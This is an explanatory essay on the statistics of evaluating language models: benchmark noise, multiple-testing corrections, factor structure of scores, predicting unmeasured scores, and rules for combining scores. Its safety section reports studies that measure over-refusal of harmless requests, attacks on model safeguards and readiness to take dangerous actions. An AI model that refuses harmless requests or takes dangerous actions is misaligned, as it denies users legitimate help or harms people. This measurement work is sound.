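| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Correct decisions, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Correct decisions, bits per byte |
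|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 60% | 29.0 | 62% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 55% | 48.0 | 80% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 68% | 41.8 | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 77% | 31.5 | 84% |

A team that chose its data by GSM8K scores at this size would have been wrong slightly more than half the time. SQuAD, a reading test, is an exception because its ratio is high but it still led to the wrong choice 40% of the time. Presumably the small models really do differ on SQuAD, but their order changes as models grow, which a measure of noise can't detect.

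The right-hand columns show the most effective of the paper's three remedies, which is to score models by bits per byte. This measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length. A small model that solves no competition problems may still gradually assign higher probability to the correct solutions. Switching to this measure improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. However, the paper's definition of decision accuracy uses the same measure to rank both the small and the large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH is the accuracy of predicting which large model will have better bits per byte, not directly which will solve more problems.

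The second remedy is to average a model's score over its last few checkpoints. For the 30-benchmark average, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when the small models had 60 million parameters. For most single benchmarks in the main results, decision accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, and for five it fell slightly. Researchers also fit curves, called scaling laws, to results from small models to predict the score of a large one. Averaging reduced the prediction error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

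The third is to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. MMLU had a higher ratio with only 16 of its subject tests than with all of them, and decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. For AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, decision accuracy was 5 points higher with six topics than with the whole set. Heineman and colleagues seem to have chosen these subset sizes after seeing the results for every size, so some of this gain may be luck. But there is independent evidence that the discarded parts were worse. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

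Adding questions reduces noise less than the standard-error formula suggests. In the study, the benefit was clear up to about 1,000 questions and then shrank for some benchmarks. Scores on AutoBencher, the largest benchmark with 33,000 questions, still fluctuated the most between checkpoints.

The ratio also changes with the size of the model, so a team can't measure it at one size and reuse the result at another. For SocialIQA, which tests judgment about social situations, the ratio fell from 8.7 for models of 1.5 billion parameters to 2.0 at 32 billion, as the models' scores bunched together. For a 500-problem version of MATH, it rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion to 4.5 at 7 billion.

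### Reading 200 scores at once

Suppose a team compares two equally good checkpoints and tests each evaluation separately at the 5% level. With n independent evaluations, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten evaluations and nearly 100% for 200. With 200, the team should expect about ten false alarms, roughly five apparent gains and five apparent drops. Someone can usually find a plausible reason for each in the latest data change.

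Statisticians have two standard corrections, both of which use p-values. A p-value is the probability that two equally good models would differ in score by at least as much as these two did.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 evaluations, the team flags a change only if its p-value is below 0.00025, which requires a difference of about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.

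The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the share of flagged changes that are false to at most 5% on average. The team sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1 × 0.05/200, the second with 2 × 0.05/200, and so on. It finds the last p-value under its limit, then flags that change and every change with a smaller p-value.

Both corrections miss real drops. Suppose that 20 of the 200 evaluations have truly fallen, each by three standard errors, and the other 180 haven't changed. The expected results are roughly:

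| Method | Real drops found, of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17 | 9 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 20% of flags may be false | 15 | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | almost none |

Bonferroni is a poor choice for most of this work, because it would miss three-quarters of the damage. The looser version of Benjamini-Hochberg seems more sensible for routine checks, since a false alarm usually leads only to a closer look. But if the score has fallen on only one of 200 evaluations, Benjamini-Hochberg is barely more sensitive than Bonferroni, and both will probably miss a drop of three standard errors. If a team needs to catch a drop on a particular evaluation, it should name that evaluation in advance and test it separately, with enough questions and repeated answers to detect the drop.

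A follow-up test of a score change has to repeat the step that may have produced the change by chance. Generating new answers to the same questions will reveal a false alarm caused by random decoding, but not one caused by an unlucky set of questions or an unlucky training seed.

These calculations assume that the evaluations are independent. Randomness in the model's answers is independent from one benchmark to another, and so is the choice of questions if the benchmarks don't share any. But noise from training can affect many benchmarks at once, because a checkpoint that is slightly worse at arithmetic will tend to score lower on every mathematics test. Correlation leaves the average number of false alarms at ten but makes them tend to occur together. If the 200 evaluations were really 20 groups of ten whose scores always rose and fell together, the chance of any false alarm would fall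 to 64%, but false alarms would come ten at a time. Ten falling mathematics scores would then be no better evidence than one. Bonferroni still works when evaluations are correlated but is stricter than it needs to be, and Benjamini-Hochberg still works when the scores tend to move in the same direction.

The mathematics behind these methods is old. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing many models on many benchmarks, describes every routine in the library as decades old. If laboratories lack an established way to interpret results from a broad suite, it isn't for want of statistical methods.

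### Averages, and the best of 1,000 checkpoints

Running more evaluations makes their average more precise, though it makes single scores harder to interpret. If each evaluation has independent noise of 0.5 points, the mean of n evaluations has noise of 0.5/√n, which is 0.16 points for ten evaluations and 0.035 for 200. A team comparing two checkpoints could then detect an across-the-board gain of about 0.1 points with 200 evaluations, compared with about 0.4 points with ten.

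Even weak correlation removes most of this advantage. If the noise in any two evaluations has a correlation of 0.1, the mean of 200 evaluations has noise of 0.16 points, the same as the mean of ten independent evaluations. Adding more hardly helps, because they share the same training noise.

One erratic benchmark can also make an average unreliable. In *Signal and Noise*, the average of the knowledge benchmarks had a ratio of only 1.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model, although TriviaQA, one of those benchmarks, had a ratio of 27. For this reason, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports some noisy benchmarks separately from the averages.

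Averaging over a broad suite also makes a drop on one evaluation hard to see. A five-point fall on one evaluation lowers the mean of ten by half a point, which the team would probably notice, but it lowers the mean of 200 by only 0.025 points, which is less than the noise.

Picking the best checkpoint creates one more error. Suppose that a team scores 1,000 equally good checkpoints with independent noise and keeps the highest. The winner's score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the true value, purely because it was the luckiest. The size of this inflation depends on what the team used to choose:

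| Score used to choose | Noise | Inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, one run | 1.48 | 4.8 points |
| IFEval, one run | 0.88 | 2.9 points |
| Mean of ten evaluations | 0.16 | 0.5 points |
| Mean of 200 evaluations | 0.035 | 0.1 points |

Choosing by a broad average is therefore much safer than choosing by one evaluation, provided that the noise is mostly independent across evaluations. These figures don't measure how much Tülu 3's highest score was inflated, because its checkpoints were not equally good. When checkpoints differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is real. That part is about half if true quality varies as much as the noise does.

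The inflation also affects later decisions, because a team that compares every new candidate with the winner's stored, lucky score can mistake a real improvement for a failure. If the stored score is 3 points too high, a checkpoint that is truly 1 point better will appear, on average, 2 points worse, and the team will probably drop a useful change. Scoring the current best model again alongside each candidate removes the part of the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. The part that comes from the choice of questions remains, and only a held-out evaluation can show how large it is.

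## Do hundreds of benchmarks measure hundreds of different things?

A model that does well on competition mathematics usually also does well on science questions and at fixing software bugs. Because scores rise and fall together, a suite of 300 benchmarks may measure far fewer than 300 different things. The number depends on which models one compares. Among released models from different companies, a few underlying quantities account for most of the variation in capability scores. A development team, however, has to choose between variants of a single model. There is much less evidence about these, but it suggests that their scores move more independently.

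### From three factors to a single index

Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores and developed factor analysis to study it. The method looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests go up and down together. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied it to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a broad public test suite. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. They therefore added a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, and again found three factors.

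Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected a general ability with four narrower ones beneath it, but that structure didn't fit. They settled on one general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variation, plus a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. (Later papers sometimes quote a higher figure, such as the 85% given by Zeng and Papailiopoulos.) The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between human cognitive tests. The choice of tests partly explains the high average. Nine of the twelve were built from MMLU subjects, and the three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more.

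Newer benchmarks give a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation.

Epoch AI publishes a one-number summary based on the same regularity. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

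expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and k_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they did take. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

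A single scale implies that the stronger of two models should do better on every benchmark. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rates each model on four abilities, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models. In a 2025 analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI also found a second component in the scores, which depended on the company that had made the model.

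Anthropic may use such an index internally. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by an outside writer, the company adapted Epoch AI's code and applied it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. If these secondhand notes are accurate, at least one frontier laboratory runs hundreds of evaluations, though it may not use that many to make decisions.

### Two numbers per model

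The most detailed case for redundancy comes from the public scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected. They merged near-duplicate entries, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 2,604 of its 11,172 cells filled, or 23.3%. They conclude that the table is "effectively rank-2", which means that this formula describes it well:

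standardized score of model m on benchmark b ≈ (a_m × p_b) + (c_m × q_b)

A standardized score is the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the benchmark's average. Each model has its own a_m and c_m, which stay the same on every benchmark, and each benchmark has its own p_b and q_b, which stay the same for every model. If a model's values are 1 and 0.5 and a benchmark's are 0.9 and 0.2, the formula puts the model 1.0 standard deviations above average on that benchmark. With two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, 434 numbers would replace a full table of 11,172 scores.

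Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores, filled in the table using one factor, then two, and so on, and found that two factors predicted the hidden scores best. When they repeated the test with the newest 17 models left out of the fitting, two factors still did best on a transformed scale, but on raw scores two and three factors were too close to separate.

They also examined blocks of the table that have no gaps:

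| Benchmarks | Models | Variation explained by one factor | By two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These blocks are good evidence for a strong shared factor but weak evidence that there are only two factors. Once the average is subtracted, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks there are. By a rough calculation, two factors would explain about 65% of the variation in the last block even if its scores were random. The real figure is far higher, but additional, weaker factors could easily go undetected with only six models.

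The prediction test has a similar limit. Each extra factor requires another 217 numbers, one for each model and one for each benchmark, all estimated from the same 2,604 scores. Adding a real but weak factor can make predictions worse because there is too little data to estimate it well. I read "rank 2" as the number of factors this table can support, and the benchmarks may well measure more than two things.

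The first factor is general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest on it, while Llama 3.2 1B scores lowest. The second factor separates coding and long-document tests from web-search and competition-mathematics tests, and has little to do with overall strength. Topic seems to matter surprisingly little for prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried predicting a benchmark with all the others in its category hidden, such as a mathematics test without the other mathematics tests, and found no detectable change in how well they could predict it.

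They also looked for each benchmark's closest match and found a median correlation of 0.97. Chance could account for some of these high correlations, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. If a benchmark had 100 unrelated candidates, each sharing five models with it, the best match would typically reach about 0.97 by chance. For example, GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with the search test WideSearch across five frontier models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this to the choice of models and see no meaningful link between the two tasks.

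### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If two factors describe the table, a few known scores should be enough to estimate a model's other scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor called BenchPress to do this. It works in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so that going from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%.
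2. Standardize each benchmark, using the scores that are known.
3. Estimate every cell as an overall average, plus an adjustment for the model, plus an adjustment for the benchmark, plus a two-factor correction. To fit the correction, hold the benchmarks' numbers fixed and solve for the models' numbers, then do the reverse, and repeat. A penalty discourages extreme values, and the final estimate averages ten fits from different random starting points.
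4. Reverse the first two steps to get back to ordinary scores.

Since the model's adjustment is separate from the two factors, BenchPress really describes each model with three numbers.

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. GPT-5.5 had an error of 4.7 points when it was given the scores of similar models without any names. With names, its error fell to 3.5, possibly because it had memorized published results.

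BenchPress also worked on other tables, with an error of 4.4 points on an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and 2.9 points on a table built from HELM. On the HELM table, however, guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of only 4.1 points.

To find out which benchmarks are worth running, Zeng and Papailiopoulos added them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the prediction error. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions across academic subjects), the programming contest rating Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. With these five scores known, the median error across a model's public scores was 3.93 points. With five cheaper benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the coding test Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026), it was 4.55 points.

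Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that these two figures are not estimates of how well the same five benchmarks would predict scores on new data. They chose the benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. These known scores could make up as much as 16% of the table.

A more realistic test covered 27 models, with each model's scores predicted using only models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points when five of the new model's scores, chosen at random, were known, and 2.57 points when ten were known. Known scores again counted as zero error, which lowers the median considerably when there are ten of them. An average model in the table has 31 scores, so if ten are known, only about a quarter of the remaining 21 need to have errors below 2.57 points for the median to be 2.57.

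Other researchers have found similar redundancy. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that three more tables of scores are nearly low-rank, including one that covers 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. It concludes that choosing benchmarks carefully helps most when a team can run only a few.

For many purposes, what matters is which of two models is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores predicted:

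| True gap between the two models | Pairs in the right order | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

The percentages are high because most of these pairs are far apart. Subtracting one row from another gives an estimate for the close pairs, but only a rough one, because the percentages are medians over benchmarks. By this estimate, BenchPress correctly ordered about 64% of pairs two to five points apart and did no better than chance on pairs less than two points apart.

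### From released models to checkpoints

Development teams mostly compare models with similar scores. A change to the training data may be worth keeping if it raises a score by one point, but that is about the size of the noise on many benchmarks and well below BenchPress's typical error.

Explaining 95% of the variation doesn't help much here, because released models vary so widely. Scores on Ilić and Gignac's tests had an average standard deviation of 20 points. If two factors explained 95% of the variance on such a test, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of 20 × √0.05, or about 4.5 points.

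However, BenchPress might make nearly the same error on two checkpoints of the same model because they are so similar. If it overestimated both by five points, the predicted difference between them could still be right.

But BenchPress can infer a difference only from the benchmarks the team ran. If new training data improves the model's handling of long documents but leaves its scores on the five chosen benchmarks unchanged, the predicted long-document score will not change either. So the method works for checkpoints only if training changes move scores in the same patterns that distinguish one company's models from another's.

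There are good reasons to doubt that they do. The table runs from a model with one billion parameters to GPT-5.5, so differences in general capability dominate it. Checkpoints that share a pretrained model have nearly the same general capability. They differ largely because of the team's choice of training data and methods, which often affects one skill more than others.

In Tülu 3, the later training stages raised the smaller model's scores on MATH and IFEval but lowered those on HumanEval and BigBenchHard, whereas a rise in general capability would have lifted all four. Even scores on two tests of the same skill can change differently, as those on IFEval and its unseen counterpart did when the team removed the persona data.

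Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modeling factor (−0.50). These models also differed from the others in other ways, so the instruction training may not be the cause. But if it is, post-training can raise scores on one factor and lower them on another even though the two factors are not negatively correlated.

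*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how much a correlation can depend on what is being compared. It tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU went with fewer successful attacks on the model's safeguards (correlation −0.47). After subtracting each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The same adjustment reduced the correlation between MMLU scores and a measure of cultural sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.23. Nearly all of the link between general knowledge and resistance to attack therefore came from average differences between models and between languages. The same thing could happen when a team moves from comparing companies' models to comparing its own checkpoints, although the combinations tested here were not training variants.

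None of these studies analyzed checkpoints from a single project, but a laboratory could do so with its own logs. It could take the experimental variants of one pretrained model, subtract the starting model's score on each benchmark, hide some of the score changes, and test how many factors best predict the hidden ones. The laboratory would need repeated runs to reduce noise, but the scores of Tülu 3's checkpoints would be enough for a first attempt.

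### Safety and behavior

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure and set aside eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. Then they asked whether benchmarks in the same group rank models similarly, and whether benchmarks in different groups rank them differently.

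The groups made little difference for capability benchmarks. Knowledge benchmarks, for example, correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as they did with each other. Summarization was the only exception. Among safety benchmarks, even two tests in the same group, such as refusal, bias, or detection of unsafe content, often had correlations that were near zero or negative. A concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made.

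The clearest separation was between refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues checked this by predicting which individual questions each model would get right, first from one ability shared by two benchmarks and then from a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062 for pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, compared with 0.011 for pairs of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. A team that tracks only refusal could therefore mistake increasing over-refusal for progress.

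Some benchmarks labeled as safety tests follow general capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a better score may reflect better reasoning with no change in bias.

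The way a benchmark is graded also affects which other benchmarks rank models similarly. In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Tests graded by another language model formed a particularly distinct group. Part of what looks like a common ability may therefore be skill at producing answers that a judge model scores highly.

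Other studies that compare safety with capability, or one safety test with another, mostly find weak links:

- *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality.
- *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested 18 models on benchmarks of agent safety. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22.
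- *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational uses, found six models indistinguishable on its overall score that were spread over 19.5 points on safety.

*ELBench* also reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability, but with only nine models that could easily be chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how a small sample can mislead. Two of its safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

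In the table behind BenchPress, the benchmark with the weakest match was a suite of safety tests, whose highest correlation with any other benchmark was 0.62. I think the evidence is good enough to say that general capability scores cannot replace safety scores, and that one safety benchmark often cannot replace another. It is still unclear how many separate behaviors there are to measure, since most of these studies have too few models to count factors.

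### What a handful of benchmarks would miss

Zeng and Papailiopoulos explicitly reject the conclusion that a predictable benchmark is unnecessary. Running it can still reveal where a model fails, whether the test may have been in its training data, and how it performs on new kinds of data.

Rare failures are the hardest to predict from other scores. If a change makes a model fail badly on one extra request in 1,000, its score falls by 0.1 points, and BenchPress's typical error is more than 40 times as large. Even the measured score would hardly reveal such a failure. To find it, someone has to read the failed answers or write a test that provokes the problem, and the team can do neither for a benchmark if it has only predicted the score.

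Contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data, causes two problems. If the team never runs the affected benchmark, its predicted score will look normal and nobody will notice the leak. If the affected benchmark is one of the five that the team runs, its inflated score will distort the predictions for all the others.

A difference in test settings can have the same effect. Epoch AI measured 55% accuracy on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with a claimed score of 65%. Epoch AI believes that different settings explain the gap. GPQA Diamond was the first benchmark chosen for each of the small sets described above, so a ten-point error in it would affect all of them.

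New domains are also difficult, because BenchPress can predict scores on a benchmark only if it already has scores from other models, and it does better with many. For a new test, a team could ask a language model to guess scores from a description of the tasks. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that such guesses are useful for telling which tests will be harder, but that scores are still difficult to predict accurately. Private benchmarks have a similar problem because public tables contain no scores for them. A laboratory with hundreds of private benchmarks would have to run many of its own and its competitors' models on them before it could predict anything.

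Prediction is more useful as a check on measurement. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate how reliable each prediction is, using signs such as disagreement between prediction methods. For the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. A team could predict each score before running the benchmark, then look for a broken harness if the actual score is far lower or contamination if it is far higher. If the predictions for a benchmark are repeatedly off by more than noise can explain, that benchmark probably measures something the rest of the suite doesn't.

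## How can many scores be turned into one decision?

Suppose a team has trained three checkpoints of the same model and can release only one. These are their scores, made up for this example:

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Plain mean | Standardized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 58 | 86 | 74.7 | −0.24 |
| B | 75 | 62 | 85 | 74.0 | 0.23 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70.0 | 0.01 |

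A has the highest plain mean and B has the highest standardized mean. If the team requires at least 88 on instruction following, only C qualifies. If each benchmark gets one vote, there is no winner, because A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The rules give different results because they differ in how much a point on one benchmark counts relative to a point on another.

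### Averages

The plain mean gives a point the same weight on every benchmark. Checkpoint A leads B by five points in mathematics and one in instruction following, so it has the higher mean despite trailing by four points in code. Equal weighting works badly when scores vary much more on one benchmark than on the others. These checkpoints differ by up to 20 points in mathematics but by no more than five on the other two benchmarks, so mathematics largely decides the result. Even when the spreads are similar, a point may be easier to gain on one benchmark than on another, as Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. A team that steers by the mean then has a reason to work on the easier benchmark.

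To even out the spreads, the team uses a standardized mean, which standardizes each benchmark's scores across the three candidates and then averages the results. The standard deviation is 8.5 points in mathematics and 1.6 in code, so one point in code counts as much as about five in mathematics. B moves into first place and A falls to last.

Scores on a benchmark can be close together because the candidates are equally good at it. On a coding test the size of HumanEval, a four-point gap between single runs could easily be due to chance, but standardizing the scores would magnify it.

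The result also depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose the team adds a discarded checkpoint D, with scores of 78, 40 and 80. Nobody would release D, since A beats it on all three benchmarks. But D's poor code score widens the spread in code, so each point there counts for less, and A now beats B by 0.47 to 0.32. A team can prevent this by calculating the spreads once, from a fixed set of reference models. The standardized mean then becomes a weighted mean whose weights depend on the choice of reference models.

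In an ordinary weighted mean, the team chooses the weights directly:

weighted mean = (w₁ × score₁) + (w₂ × score₂) + … , where the weights add up to 1

Any of the three checkpoints can win, depending on the weights. If the other two benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once code has more than 43% of the weight, and C wins once instruction following has more than 69%. The advantage of this rule is that it shows how much a point on one benchmark is worth relative to a point on another. A team that gives code 50% of the weight and mathematics 25% has decided that one point in code is worth two in mathematics.

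A weighted mean can fail to select a balanced model. Suppose that on two benchmarks, model A scores 90 and 50, model B scores 50 and 90, and model C scores 68 on both. No choice of weights makes C win, because either A or B always has a weighted mean of at least 70. A team that wants the balanced model needs another rule, such as a minimum score of 60 on each benchmark.

A team can also weight skills unequally by accident. If it adds a second code benchmark on which the checkpoints score the same as on the first, code becomes half of the plain mean, and B overtakes A by 71.0 to 70.5. Averaging the two code benchmarks first, and then averaging the three skills, puts A ahead again.

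Tülu 3's twelve-row average gave knowledge three times the weight of safety, because three rows measured knowledge and only one measured safety. When the smaller model's safety score fell by 7.6 points after the supervised stage, that drop lowered the average by 0.6 points. It would have lowered an average of the six skill averages by 1.3 points.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses the same two-step approach at a lower level. It first averages the metrics within each benchmark, so that a benchmark with many metrics doesn't get more weight. It also reports an average rank as well as an average score.

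When scores are averaged by cluster, the result depends on the choice of clusters, which the next section describes for Olmo 3. A noisy benchmark that is alone in its cluster gets the whole cluster's weight. And if a safety cluster contains both refusal and over-refusal, whose scores tend to move in opposite directions, a model can get much worse at one without changing the cluster's average.

### Votes

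Voting rules use only the order of the models on each benchmark, so a team can combine accuracy with response time without deciding how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth. However, a 20-point lead counts the same as a one-point lead.

Majority voting between two models always gives a winner or a tie, but a series of such votes can return a team to a model it has already replaced. Suppose that A is the current best model. The team replaces it with C, which beats A on code and instruction following, and then replaces C with B, which beats C on mathematics and code. If someone now tests A again, it beats B on mathematics and instruction following, so the team returns to A after three changes that each counted as an improvement.

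The win rate, which HELM uses, gives each model the share of its head-to-head comparisons that it wins, across all opponents and all benchmarks. A, B and C each win three of their six comparisons and tie at 50%. More generally, any voting rule that treats all models and all benchmarks alike must end in a tie here, because each checkpoint comes first once, second once and last once. Adding a discarded checkpoint breaks the tie, and who wins depends on which one the team adds:

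| Scores of the added checkpoint | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 78, 40, 80 | 67% | 56% | 56% |
| 70, 61, 80 | 56% | 67% | 44% |
| 50, 59, 88 | 44% | 56% | 67% |

In each case, the winner is better than the added checkpoint on all three benchmarks.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) collects eight voting rules for benchmarks. The plurality rule counts how often a model comes first. The Borda rule gives points for every position and produces the same order as the win rate. The Copeland rule takes the number of rivals a model beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it.

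Rofin and colleagues applied five of the rules to the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older suites of language tests. On GLUE, all five ranked the same system first among the 30 as the plain mean did. On SuperGLUE, three of the five ranked a different system first. The choice of rule made a large difference lower in the rankings, and the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places on GLUE.

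They also built each leaderboard one system at a time, in random order, and counted how often a new system changed the order of two systems already there. On GLUE this happened about eight times per leaderboard with the Borda rule, about three times with Copeland, and never with the plain mean.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

These failures are examples of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that turn several rankings into one overall ranking. With at least three models and at least two benchmarks, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

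- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of benchmark rankings.
- **Social ordering:** it always gives a complete and consistent order, with no circles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every benchmark ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no benchmark whose preferences always decide the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two models.

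Majority voting breaks the social ordering condition, and the win rate breaks independence.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the plain mean, because the mean uses scores and not just rankings. The mean always gives a consistent order, and it ranks A above B if A is better on every benchmark. How it ranks A and B depends only on their own scores, so adding D doesn't change their order. It breaks Arrow's independence condition only in the sense that the ranking depends on how far apart the two models are on each benchmark, as well as on which one is ahead.

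But Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's impossibility holds even with scores if their scales can't be compared, meaning that each benchmark's scale could be stretched or shifted separately without changing what its scores mean. A team escapes Arrow's theorem by deciding how much a point on each benchmark is worth relative to the others. Using the plain mean treats a point on every benchmark as worth the same.

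The theorem means that no ranking rule works for every combination of rankings, but the combinations a team gets from its own suite may cause no trouble.

Zhang and Hardt measured how far the ranking on real benchmarks that average scores can change if someone replaces some of the official answers with random ones. If half the mathematics questions in the example get random answers, the three checkpoints score about 40, 37.5 and 30 in mathematics. Their order is unchanged, but the plain mean now favors B over A. Randomizing part of a benchmark shrinks the gaps between scores on it, which has the same effect as reducing its weight.

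Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of such changes that would disturb each ranking most, and called the size of the disturbance sensitivity. They also measured diversity, which is how much the tasks in a suite disagree about the order of the models. Across seven real suites and three constructed for comparison, sensitivity and diversity had a correlation of 0.96. The constructed suites include one with identical tasks and one with random tasks, which probably raises the correlation, but the real suites show the same pattern. At worst, 11% of pairs of models changed places in GLUE, whose tasks mostly agree, compared with 54% in the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagree much more.

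Even mild changes to the weights had large effects on that leaderboard, which has six tasks. When no task could lose more than half of its weight, the worst-case weights still moved one of the 100 models by about 45 places. These were the most damaging weights a search could find, so an ordinary disagreement about weights would usually matter less.

They ran a similar test on eleven suites that use win rates, adding lower-ranked models and checking how the order of the top fifth changed. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61. But in more than half of the suites, at least one top model could move half the length of the ranking.

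A broad suite is useful because its parts disagree, and for the same reason its overall ranking depends heavily on the weights.

### When rankings are consistent enough

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, look for a way out through the universal domain condition. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions if the rankings have enough structure. The paper tests for three kinds, and any one of them is sufficient, although the first two also require an odd number of rankings:

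- **Single-peaked:** the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each ranking has one favorite spot and gets steadily less favorable in both directions away from it. With three models, this means that at least one of them never comes last.
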